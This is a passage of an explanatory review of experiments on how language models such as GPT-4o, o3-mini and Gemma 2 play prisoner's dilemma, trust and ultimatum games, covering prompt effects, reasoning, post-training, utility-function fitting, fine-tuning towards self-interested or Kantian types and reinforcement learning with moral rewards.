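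Lu and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o's choices don't match its estimates of other players. It repaid cooperation 98% of the time but expected only 67% of others to do so. This isn't irrational in itself, since someone can be kinder than average and know it. A harder test is whether the choices would earn the most points if the estimates were right.

Self-interest can explain investing. With payoffs of 80/50/30/20, GPT-4o expected 60% of trustees to give back, so investing was worth an average of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 points, against a safe 30. An equal offer also gave up little on average. With payoffs of 80/50/20/10, GPT-4o expected 61% of responders to accept the unequal split, which made that split worth about 53 points, against 50 for the equal one. Self-interest doesn't explain GPT-4o's choices when it moved second. As trustee with payoffs of 80/50/30/20, it gave back 86%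 of the time, which left it 30 points worse off each time.

OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated, invested or offered an equal split, yet accepted every unequal offer. Lu and colleagues call this behaviour rational and sensitive to incentives. It matches backward induction, but backward induction predicts the same choices for all six sets of payoffs in each game, so these results can't show whether the models took the payoffs into account.

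This strategy would not always earn the most against real people either. On average, o3-mini expected 6% of second movers to repay cooperation, but 31% of people did. With payoffs of 80/75/30/20, where half of the people in Tilburg repaid cooperation, a first mover would have earned about 48 points by cooperating and 32 by defecting.

### How much depends on the prompt?

Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with the original Tilburg instructions as the system prompt. Most of its choices barely changed, but after a defection it cooperated 95% of the time, compared with 2% under the reworded instructions. Whether GPT-4o appears to let others exploit it therefore depends on the prompt, although Lu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as qualitatively similar.

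One possible cause is a sentence in the reworded prompt that tells participants to make the decision they think will maximise their points. The original instructions explain how points become money, but give advice about earning as much as possible only for the guesses. The two prompts differ in many other ways, so this explanation is uncertain. If the sentence did have an effect, it is unclear why GPT-4o still almost never defected against a cooperator, which would also have maximised its points.

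The models were given an instruction to maximise their own points, which complicates the comparison with people, who never received it. The instruction makes GPT-4o's generosity more surprising and the selfishness of o3-mini and o4-mini less so, because those two may just have been following it.

The sample answers in the prompt may also have influenced the models. The first sample for the dilemma began "1 | 1 | 0", which means cooperating first, repaying cooperation and punishing defection. GPT-4o nearly always gave this same strategy. The samples can't determine the answer alone, since o3-mini and o4-mini played differently on the same tasks. But an experimenter could easily have varied them, and could also have swapped the codes so that 1 sometimes meant defection.

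The trust game has a more serious problem, because the prompt that Lu and colleagues published contradicts itself. Under the rules, the game ends if player A chooses LEFT, and player B moves only after RIGHT. In the payoff lines, however, B's choice affects the payoffs after LEFT, while RIGHT gives fixed amounts. LEFT therefore means keeping the money according to the rules and investing it according to the payoffs. This doesn't affect the results if it is only a misprint in the appendix, but if GPT-4o received the text as printed, it is unclear which game the 97% investment rate describes.

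Other experiments suggest that models play trustingly under other prompts too. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play a trust game between November 2023 and January 2024. The sender could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which the experimenters tripled. None of the three chatbots played like a purely self-interested person, and in the one-shot game they sent about as much as the 82 women in an earlier laboratory experiment did. But their reactions to the other player's moves looked random. Ou and colleagues also had each chatbot play both sides of 30 one-shot games in a single query, whereas a true one-shot game has two separate players who meet once.

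In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the currency made no difference. But when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 returned to cooperation in the third round. This is a reasonable response to new information, because an accidental defection is weak evidence of what the other player will do next. GPT-4o's reversal in the Tilburg games is harder to defend, because the payoffs and available moves were the same under both prompts.

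### Does reasoning make models selfish?

The contrast between GPT-4o and o3-mini suggests that models become selfish when they work through a problem before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this in four families of models, with 100 trials for each model in each game. The table gives cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma.

| Developer | Model without explicit reasoning | Cooperated | Reasoning model or mode | Cooperated |
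|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 3 | R1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 |

The drop is large for OpenAI's and Google's models, but GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o by itself in a public goods game. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when they made it work through 15 intermediate steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut its contributions by more than half.

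These results are good evidence that reasoning can change GPT-4o's choice, but perhaps not that it does so by revealing which choice is in the model's interest. GPT-4o generated the list of reasoning steps, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A list that ended with a check on fairness might have had a different effect.

Reasoning can also reduce a whole group's earnings. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Groups made up only of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups made up only of o1, a reasoning model, earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o's contributions declined over time.

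Still, the other two families in the table show that reasoning alone doesn't determine whether a model cooperates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without explicit reasoning. In the centipede game, GPT-5.4 stopped early even though Saponara and colleagues had switched reasoning off for every model. Among the newer reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested, some kept cooperating in the last round and others systematically defected. De Melo and colleagues note that these models also differ from their predecessors in training data, scale and safety training, so comparing generations can't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

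### What does post-training change?

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, usually supervised fine-tuning and then training on human preferences or other rewards. Lu and colleagues suggest that this training may explain why GPT-4o puts others first, because it emphasises being helpful and harmless. If so, base models should be less cooperative than post-trained ones.

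In small open models, by contrast, training after the base stage seems to reduce cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the finished version. Copies of the same model played one another for 200 rounds. In one three-player game, similar to the prisoner's dilemma, each player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. When the models could see the last forty rounds, base models cooperated about 54% of the time, fine-tuned models about 14% and finished models about 10%.

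The base models' rate in this game stayed between 53% and 54% however large the benefit to others was, which is about what a model would score by picking at random. They weren't guessing in every game, since they chose the cooperative option about 87% of the time in one that rewards coordination. Some of the apparent loss of cooperation in the finished models may come from paying more attention to the payoffs. In a public goods game, their contributions fell from 42% to 31% as contributing became more expensive, while the base models' contributions fell only from 60% to 57%.

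*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a single model, Llama-3-8B, by reading off which answer each successive layer favours. In the base model, the probability of cooperating reached about 99% in the late layers and stayed high. In the instruction-trained version, the last layer shifted back towards defection, so post-training restrained a cooperative tendency that was already present.

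In *Coopshift*, a longer record of past play also reduced cooperation more after post-training. Seeing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 in the finished versions. Some finished models show much larger drops. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 99% when it saw one past round to 25% when it saw eighty, although Gemma-3-12B's stayed at 100%.

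A one-shot test is a poor predictor of repeated play. GPT-4o cooperated about 97% of the time as first mover in the Tilburg dilemmas, but only 43% of the time over 20 rounds in de Melo and colleagues' experiment. Half of the scripted opponents there were designed to exploit the model, so the lower figure partly reflects sensible retaliation.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well models predict human choices, rather than how they play. It compared 120 pairs, each a base model and its post-trained version, on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, the post-trained models predicted better by about four to one, and their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium.

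Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes models towards how people ought to behave and away from how they actually behave once they have a history of favours and grudges. Even where post-trained models predict people better than base models do, they can still be inaccurate. In the one-shot Tilburg games, GPT-4o expected 67% of second movers to repay cooperation, but only 31% did.

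The two experiments on GPT-4o show that wording and reasoning can each change a single model's choices. Neither readily explains why models from different companies play so differently with the same prompt, or why Gemini stopped cooperating when it reasoned while Claude continued. Differences in post-training are a plausible cause. Affonso favours this explanation but accepts that comparing finished models can't establish it. Researchers would need to test the same commercial model before and after each stage of training, as Liu and colleagues did with open models.

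## How is a game turned into worked examples for fine-tuning?

Researchers can see what an extra stage of training does by adding it to a finished model and repeating the test. Lu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, training one version to play like a purely self-interested person and another to play like a person who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

People disagree about what to do in a game, so their behaviour doesn't supply a single desired answer for each training example. In Tilburg, about a third of second movers repaid cooperation. Lu and colleagues therefore calculated the answers from a utility function for each type of player. Researchers can also fit the same function to a model's choices to estimate its apparent preferences.

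### The utility function

Lu and colleagues took their formula from van Leeuwen and Alger, who had used it to describe the people in Tilburg. It has four terms:

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × Kantian payoff − α × shortfall − β × lead

A player's own payoff is the number of points it expects, given its strategy and its beliefs about the other player. Each player is equally likely to move first or second, so this is an average over both roles.

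The Kantian payoff is what the player would expect to earn if the other player used the same strategy. The name refers to Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Since a coin flip decides who moves first, the Kantian payoff equals half of what the pair would earn together. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, it is R if both players cooperate, P if both defect, and (T + S)/2 if one exploits the other. The weight κ (kappa) sets how much the Kantian payoff counts. At 0 the player ignores it, and at 0.5 it counts as much as the player's own payoff.

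The last two terms concern inequality. The shortfall is how many points behind the player expects to finish, and α (alpha), its envy, is the utility it loses for each of those points. The lead is how many points ahead it expects to finish, and β (beta), its guilt, is the utility it loses for each point of lead.

Suppose the payoffs are 90/65/25/10, the other player has cooperated, and κ is 0. Defecting earns the second mover 90 and leaves the other player with 10, a lead of 80. With a guilt weight β of 0.24, the lead lowers the value of defecting by 19.2 to 70.8, which still beats the 65 from cooperating. With a weight of 0.61, the value falls to 41.2, and the second mover cooperates. In general, cooperating in return is best when β exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), which is about 0.31 here. Envy discourages cooperation in this game, because only a player who cooperates can end up behind.

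### How do researchers fit it to a model's choices?

When researchers fit the formula, they know the choices and the stated beliefs, and they look for the weights that would make those choices most probable. They also need an assumption about mistakes, since nobody follows a formula perfectly. Lu and colleagues again copied the method used for the Tilburg data:

probability of a strategy = exp(its utility/λ) ÷ the sum of exp(utility/λ) over all strategies in the game

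The parameter λ (lambda) measures noise in the player's choices. When it is close to zero, the player almost always picks the best strategy, and when it is very large, the player chooses nearly at random. The table gives estimates for people and for GPT-4o before fine-tuning, based on all eighteen games together.

| Parameter | People in Tilburg | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.16 | 0.04 |
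| Guilt (β) | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Noise (λ) | 7.19 | 1.77 |

According to these estimates, if one strategy has five more units of utility than another, people are twice as likely to choose it, while GPT-4o is about 17 times as likely, which makes GPT-4o much more predictable. Its guilt weight of 0.61 is extreme if taken literally. A player with that weight who was ahead would give the other player points one for one until they were level, because it would lose one point each time but reduce its lead by two.

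A simpler description of GPT-4o is that it nearly always cooperates unless the other player has defected. Lu and colleagues suspect a fixed rule like this, and it makes the guilt estimate hard to interpret. Across the six prisoner's dilemmas and six trust games, the highest guilt weight a second mover needs to repay cooperation or trust is 0.5625, at payoffs of 90/45/15/10. If envy and κ are zero, any higher weight gives the same best reply in all twelve games. GPT-4o's choices can therefore show that its guilt weight is above 0.5625, but they give little indication of how far above. The exact estimate probably depends a good deal on its few exceptions, such as the 10% of sessions in which it didn't repay cooperation at 90/45/15/10.

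The published estimates of guilt and envy disagree. Lu and colleagues give guilt as 0.61 and envy as 0.04 in both the January and February 2026 versions of their paper. Chen and colleagues, describing the same experiment in 2026, give 0.67 and 0.18, with a Kantian weight that they can't distinguish from zero. Neither paper explains the difference. Chen and colleagues' figures may come from an earlier version of the analysis, since they cite Lu and colleagues' paper with a 2025 date.

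The two guilt weights predict the same replies in all twelve games. An evaluator would need a game such as 90/39/15/10 to tell them apart, because repaying cooperation there is best only if the guilt weight is above about 0.64. The two envy weights predict different replies in the ultimatum game at 80/50/20/10. With an envy weight of 0.18, accepting the unequal split is worth 20 − 0.18 × 60 = 9.2, slightly less than the 10 points from rejecting it. With a weight of 0.04, accepting is worth 17.6. GPT-4o accepted 96% of the time, which fits the 0.04 weight much better.

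Lu and colleagues call their estimates a compact summary of behaviour and caution that the numbers have no direct psychological meaning. Chen and colleagues go further and want evaluators to use an estimated utility function to predict what a model will do with new payoffs. That could work well for a model whose choices change with the payoffs. But if a model plays nearly the same way whatever the payoffs, the function will predict the same behaviour in similar games and be a poor guide to how tempting the payoffs would have to be before the model stopped cooperating.

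### Could a prompt do the same job?

Prompting takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning, so Lu and colleagues also tried persona prompting, which means telling GPT-4o what type of player to be. They compare a prompt to a contract that governs a particular interaction, and fine-tuning to choosing a participant who already has the right preferences. In one system prompt, they told GPT-4o to be purely self-interested and earn as many points as possible. In the other, they told it to weigh its own points against whether its action would turn out well if the other participant did the same.

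| GPT-4o in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates first | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Self-interested persona | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| Kantian persona | 99% | 99% | 0% |

The self-interested persona failed to make GPT-4o maximise its own payoff. A second mover always earns more by defecting, but GPT-4o almost always cooperated after the first mover did, even at 90/45/15/10, where this halved its payoff. It also cooperated more often after a defection than it had under the standard prompt, which lowered its payoff too, so its behaviour looks more like confusion than generosity.

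The Kantian persona barely changed how GPT-4o played this game. With the persona, GPT-4o repaid cooperation in 98% of sessions when the payoffs were 90/45/15/10. A player that weighted its own payoff and the Kantian payoff equally would never repay cooperation in that case, as the second worked example below shows.

Lu and colleagues conclude that prompting changes surface behaviour without giving the model the underlying decision logic. The result shows that a short description of a type isn't enough for GPT-4o. But the comparison with fine-tuning is uneven, because the persona prompts contained no formula, weights or procedure, while the fine-tuning data contained hundreds of complete solutions. The 20-character limit also left GPT-4o no room to reason in writing.

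A fairer test would put the formula and a few worked examples in the prompt and give the model room to calculate. Lu and colleagues accept that a more elaborate prompt might produce the desired behaviour, but they argue that this would hard-code a decision rule when the model is used. That is a drawback if the prompt has to change for every new situation, but a general formula might not need to change, and they report no test of one.

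### One game, two correct answers

The self-interested type, or *homo economicus*, has κ, α and β equal to zero, so it cares only about its own payoff. The Kantian type, or *homo moralis*, comes from a 2013 paper by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull. Lu and colleagues gave it a κ of 0.5 and no envy or guilt. They also call the two types the rational agent and the moral agent.

Neither type is typical of people. Van Leeuwen and Alger found that two or three types describe their participants well, and that each combines some Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead of others, behind them, or both. The two targets are deliberate simplifications, and training GPT-4o towards either isn't meant to make it more human.

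The formula's answer depends on beliefs about the other player. Both types assume that 33% of players cooperate when they move first, 28% repay cooperation, and 11% cooperate after a defection. These figures are averages of what people in Tilburg guessed about one another, although Lu and colleagues describe them as how often those people cooperated. The actual rates were 30%, 31% and 6%.

The published example of a training answer uses payoffs of 90/81/38/34. As in the tests, the three digits of an answer give the first move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection, and 1 means cooperate.

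The self-interested type starts with its replies. After cooperation it can have 81 for cooperating or 90 for defecting, so it defects. After a defection it can have 34 or 38, so it defects again. It then compares its first moves:

- Cooperating is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16.
- Defecting is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72.

It therefore cooperates first, and its full answer is 1|0|0. It hopes for cooperation from others but would never repay it.

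Lu and colleagues give only the self-interested solution to this game, but their formula also gives the Kantian one. The Kantian type has to compare complete strategies, because the Kantian payoff depends on how the moves fit together. With 1|0|0, it expects the 47.16 above as first mover and 0.33 × 90 + 0.67 × 38 = 55.16 as second mover, an average of 51.16. If both players used this strategy, the first would cooperate and the second would exploit it, for a Kantian payoff of (90 + 34)/2 = 62. Weighting 51.16 and 62 equally gives a utility of about 56.6.

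With 1|1|0, the player reciprocates cooperation. This lowers its own expected payoff slightly, to about 49.7, but if both players used this strategy, each would get 81. The utility is (49.7 + 81)/2, or about 65.3, which is the highest of the eight strategies, so the Kantian type answers 1|1|0.

Any κ above roughly 0.07 would give the same answer as 0.5, because repaying cooperation lowers the player's own expected payoff by about 1.5 points and raises the Kantian payoff by 19. The average weight estimated for people, 0.10, would therefore be enough.

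The same game shows how Kantian concern differs from altruism. A pure altruist who values the other player's points as much as its own would answer 1|1|1, because cooperating after a defection raises the total from 76 points to 124. The Kantian type doesn't. If everyone used its strategy, nobody would defect first, so its Kantian payoff is the same whatever it plans to do after a defection, and it makes that choice out of self-interest.

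### When the Kantian type exploits a cooperator

The Kantian type behaves very differently at 90/45/15/10, one of the six prisoner's dilemmas from Tilburg. Two players earn 90 points in total if they both cooperate and 100 if one exploits the other. The table applies the formula to four of the eight strategies. Lu and colleagues don't publish a worked answer for this game.

| Strategy | Own payoff | Kantian payoff | Utility when κ = 0.5 |
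|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 | 29.83 | 50 | 39.91 |
| 1 0 0 | 29.78 | 50 | 39.89 |
| 1 1 0 | 22.35 | 45 | 33.68 |
| 0 0 0 | 31.50 | 15 | 23.25 |

The best strategy is 0|0|1. The player defects when moving first, defects if the other player has cooperated, and cooperates if the other player has defected. If both players did this, the first mover would get 90 and the second would get 10. Because a coin flip decides who moves first, each could expect 50 on average, which is better than the 45 from mutual cooperation.

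Few people would call this moral behaviour, but it follows from the formula. The Kantian type has no envy or guilt, so it accepts a 90 to 10 result as long as both players had the same chance of getting the 90. That makes some sense in a laboratory where a coin toss decides the roles. Outside the laboratory, the roles are often fixed, with one side always having to trust the other, and the same strategy would then favour the same side every time.

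The margin over 1|0|0 is only 0.025. The answer would change to 1|0|0 if the player believed that 28.3% of second movers repay cooperation, instead of 28%. The self-interested answer also changes with the beliefs. With the guesses that Lu and colleagues used, defecting first is worth 23.25 and cooperating first 19.80, so the answer is 0|0|0. With the actual average rates from Tilburg, defecting first is worth 19.50 and cooperating first 20.85, so the answer is 1|0|0. A training example contains only the correct answer and doesn't show how close the alternatives were.

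### The 400 examples

Lu and colleagues produced 400 examples for each type, all from the sequential prisoner's dilemma. Each has its own set of payoffs, chosen from the whole numbers between 0 and 100, which allow about four million different games. An example is a short conversation with three messages:

- The system message tells the model to act as a strategic decision-maker and maximise expected utility. For the Kantian type it also explains the Kantian payoff and how to weight it.
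- The user's message describes the game and its payoffs with neutral labels such as LEFT and RIGHT, and asks for an answer in the three-digit format.
- The assistant's message sets out the beliefs, works through the calculation, gives the answer and explains it.

They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They compare their method to deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains models to reason about written safety policies. Their method is attractive partly because nobody has to judge which answers are good, and anyone with the formula can check them.

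The published templates have some problems. The user's message includes an instruction to assume that the other player is also a strategic decision-maker, but the solution is based on an average human, who sometimes cooperates after a defection. In the Kantian template's rule for replying to a defection, one term applies when the player cooperates first but should apply when it defects first. Followed literally, that rule would give 1|1|1 at 90/81/38/34 instead of 1|1|0. The trained models' choices suggest that Lu and colleagues calculated the final answers correctly. But if the examples contained the printed rule, GPT-4o learned from some explanations that don't lead to the answers given.

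They also had to make sure that the examples taught the target type. If an altruist would give the same answer as the Kantian type in every example, the model could just as well learn altruism. They therefore calculated what rival types would do, including altruists and players who dislike inequality, and looked for games in which the target type's answer differed from every rival's. These games supplied 320 of the 400 examples, and a random selection supplied the other 80.

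This filter may have left the self-interested type with the same answer in every example. That type always defects when it moves second, so it can only answer 0|0|0 or 1|0|0. Envy is only a reason not to cooperate in this game, so whenever a self-interested player would answer 0|0|0, an envious player would too. Lu and colleagues say that they wanted to separate the self-interested type from players who dislike being behind, and that they included many games where cooperating first is best. If the rivals included a purely envious player, the filter would have removed every 0|0|0 example, and all 320 filtered examples must have had the answer 1|0|0.

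With the beliefs they used, 1|0|0 is the right answer in about 12% of randomly chosen games, but by the same calculation it would have been right in roughly 330 of the 400 training examples. So a model could have done well in training by always giving that answer and ignoring the payoffs.

### How did the trained models play?

Lu and colleagues next had both trained models play the same eighteen games as before, in 50 sessions each, and then tested them on safety benchmarks, moral dilemmas and pricing. The table compares the models' play in the six prisoner's dilemmas with the formula's answers for the beliefs used in training.

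| Payoffs | Self-interested type: formula | Self-interested type: trained model | Kantian type: formula | Kantian type: trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/45/15/10 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | Mixed |
| 90/55/20/10 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 80/65/25/20 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 90/65/25/10 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| Both games with R = 75 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |

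GPT-4o repaid cooperation 98% of the time before it was trained to be self-interested, and never afterwards. No persona prompt produced nearly as large a change. The effect persisted when the test prompt didn't tell the model what type of player it was.

The self-interested model's first moves are less impressive. It cooperated first in every session of all six dilemmas, although the formula recommends this in only one. Its own predictions about second movers don't justify it either. In the dilemma with payoffs of 90/45/15/10, it predicted that about half of second movers would repay cooperation and 47% would cooperate after a defection. Given those predictions, the expected payoff is about 50 points for defecting first and 27.5 for cooperating. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency and suggest that it comes from the many training games in which cooperating first was best.

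The test format may have made this worse. The models were trained to write out a calculation before answering, but if the 20-character limit also applied to them, as the identical test conditions imply, they had no space to do so. A model is then likely to give the answer it saw most often in training. Letting the trained models write out their reasoning would show whether they had learned to do the calculation or only to give the most common answer.

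In the Kantian model, by contrast, the effect of training is hard to see. On average it cooperated first 98% of the time, repaid cooperation 89% of the time and cooperated after 6% of defections. All three rates are within ten percentage points of GPT-4o's before training. In most of these games the Kantian answer is to cooperate first, repay cooperation and defect after a defection (1|1|0), which GPT-4o nearly always did before training.

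Only 90/45/15/10 shows a clear difference. There the Kantian model repaid cooperation 32% of the time, down from 90% before training, and cooperated after 38% of defections, up from 2%. Both changes are in the direction the formula predicts, although the model still cooperated first in 90% of sessions. It did not adjust in the same way at 90/55/20/10, where it always repaid cooperation even though the formula narrowly favours exploiting a cooperator.

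Stronger evidence comes from a second pair of models, which Lu and colleagues trained without "identity cues", apparently the lines that tell the model what kind of decision-maker it is. The Kantian model in this pair played 0|0|1 in every session at 90/45/15/10, and almost always played 1|1|0 in the other five dilemmas. It had evidently learned something about how the payoffs determine the answer, though a single game can't show how precisely. A habit left over from GPT-4o would not easily explain the result, since GPT-4o had almost never cooperated with a defector in the 90/45/15/10 game, and neither would a general lesson in being nice.

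Lu and colleagues cite the comparison between the two pairs as a sign that identity cues matter little. This holds for the self-interested models in this game, which both played 1|0|0, but less so for the Kantian models, whose answers at 90/45/15/10 were mixed with the cues and completely consistent without them.

Training also changed the models' predictions about other players. The main Kantian model, which played 1|1|0 in five of the dilemmas, predicted that in those games about 90% of others would cooperate first and about 90% would repay cooperation. Every training example had given these figures as 33% and 28%. A player using Kantian reasoning considers what would happen if others did the same, but doesn't have to believe that they will. The model seems to have turned this hypothetical into a prediction, and a player who expects 90% of strangers to repay cooperation could lose a lot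 of points to real people.

### Do the estimates show the intended types?

Finally, Lu and colleagues fitted the utility function to the trained models' choices in all eighteen games. They could then compare the estimated weights with the ones they had chosen to produce the training answers.

| Parameter | Self-interested type: target | Self-interested type: estimate | Kantian type: target | Kantian type: estimate |
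|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Guilt (β) | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The Kantian model's Kantian weight rose from 0.05 to 0.41, most of the way to its target of 0.5. The self-interested model's guilt also moved in the right direction, falling from 0.61 to 0.22. The remaining guilt probably reflects the trust game, where the model often gave something back. It can't come from the model's replies in the prisoner's dilemma, where it never repaid cooperation. But the self-interested model's Kantian weight rose from 0.05 to 0.17, when it should have fallen to 0.

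Lu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the rise. The training set may have been too small or too narrow, or the choices may not determine κ very precisely. The second problem can arise when a player's beliefs about others resemble its own strategy, because its own payoff and the Kantian payoff are then nearly the same. That explanation doesn't fit the self-interested model well, because the model always played 1|0|0 in the dilemmas while its beliefs about others were all close to 50%.

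The model's habit of cooperating first may also explain the 0.17. At 90/45/15/10, the Kantian payoff is 50 for 1|0|0 but only 15 for 0|0|0, so a model that always cooperates first, for whatever reason, will look somewhat Kantian when researchers fit this formula to its choices. If this habit is the cause, the 0.17 reflects how the researchers selected the examples, not moral concern.

Beliefs that resemble the player's own strategy are more of a problem for the Kantian model, whose predictions of others' play were close to its own choices. Its estimates also include a guilt weight of 0.44, although the type it was trained to imitate has none. Guilt and Kantian concern can both explain why a player reciprocates cooperation, and in five of the six dilemmas GPT-4o made nearly the same choices before and after this training. The two motives are easiest to distinguish when 2R is less than T +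 S, because a sufficiently guilty player still reciprocates cooperation while a Kantian one exploits it. Only one of the six dilemmas has such payoffs, so a test with more of them would make it much clearer which motive describes the model.

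## How is a game turned into a reinforcement-learning episode?

Lu and colleagues had to work out the right answer to every training game in advance. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it needs only a score for each move. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to train the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on the prisoner's dilemma. They chose a small model because many agents are likely to use models that can run on individual devices. A program calculated the moral rewards from a stated moral rule, not only from the model's own points.

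### One episode, step by step

The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves and payoffs of 4/3/1/0. The prompt calls cooperation "action1" and defection "action2" and never names the game, because Tennant and colleagues didn't want the model to repeat what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma. Against a fixed opponent, an episode runs as follows:

1. A program makes up a previous round at random, for example one in which the model defected and the opponent cooperated.
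2. The model receives a prompt with the payoff table and the moves and points from that round. It sees nothing earlier.
3. The model answers with the name of an action, and the opponent moves at the same time.
4. The program calculates the reward. The moves just made become the previous round in the next prompt.
5. After five rounds, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters.

In some runs, the opponent played a fixed strategy, tit-for-tat, and each episode had five rounds. In others, the opponent was a second language model learning at the same time, and each episode had only three rounds to save memory. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, so a model facing tit-for-tat made 5,000 moves. Tennant and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds.

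The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares the reward for each answer with a predicted reward. It makes answers that scored above the prediction more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far a single update can change the model. A separate penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original Gemma, which helps the model keep writing coherent text.

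The model loses 6 points for any answer other than the two action names. Tennant and colleagues could have blocked such answers, but they worried that this might hide undesirable behaviour. The untrained Gemma rarely gave a legal answer, so training had to teach it the answer format as well as how to play. In about one in six early runs, the model never gave a legal answer, and the researchers left those runs out of the analysis.

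### The four rewards

Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

- **Game:** the model's own points.
- **Deontological:** −3 if the model defects after the other player cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- **Utilitarian:** the model's points plus the other player's points.
- **Game + deontological:** the model's own points, minus 3 if it defects after the other player cooperated in the previous round.

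The names come from moral philosophy. Deontological theories judge an act by whether it follows a rule, and utilitarian theories by how much good it does for everyone. The table gives the reward in every possible situation.

| Other player's previous move | Model's move | Other player's move | Game | Deontological | Utilitarian | Game + deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
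| Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Defect | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Within a single round, defecting always earns one point more under the game reward, and cooperating always earns two points more under the utilitarian reward. For example, a model with the utilitarian reward gets 4 if it cooperates while the other player defects, but only 2 if both defect. Under the combined reward, cooperating earns two points more if the other player cooperated last time and one point less if the other player defected, so the best move is to copy the other player's last move. The deontological reward penalises defecting against a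 cooperator and otherwise favours neither move.

### What each reward produced

Training against tit-for-tat mostly led to the behaviour expected from these figures. With the game reward, Gemma ended up defecting nearly 100% of the time, while with the utilitarian reward it learned to maintain mutual cooperation.

With the combined reward, the model avoided defecting against a cooperator and cooperated about half the time overall. This would be consistent with the model having learned tit-for-tat itself. When two tit-for-tat players start from a random previous round, they always cooperate, always defect or take turns exploiting each other, so on average each cooperates half the time.

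With the deontological reward, the model almost never broke the rule. It also learned to cooperate in general, although both moves score zero after the opponent defects. This may be because tit-for-tat cooperates with a cooperator, so once the model stopped defecting, it seldom saw its opponent defect after the first round and had little chance to learn a separate response.

When the opponent was another learning model instead of a tit-for-tat player, the results changed little for the game and deontological rewards, but the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

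The selfish model's behaviour is odd because it didn't earn the most points. If tit-for-tat begins by cooperating, a model that defects in all five rounds gets 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 points, while one that always cooperates gets 15. Tennant and colleagues describe constant defection as a Nash equilibrium against tit-for-tat, but it is a poor reply when more rounds follow. The model probably learned to defect because training credited each move only with the reward from its own round, ignoring the points later lost to retaliation. The game reward therefore produced a shortsighted player, and the experiment doesn't show whether a selfish model trained to maximise its total points would have needed a moral reward to cooperate.

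The prompt also conflicts with the moral rewards, because it always asks which action the model would take to get "the highest possible score in points", even when the reward penalises the highest-scoring move. A developer might welcome a model that keeps to a moral rule when a user asks for selfish play, but this model may simply have learned to ignore the sentence about points, since following it was never rewarded. Researchers could test this by training with several different instructions and checking whether the model still responds to them where the moral rule doesn't apply.

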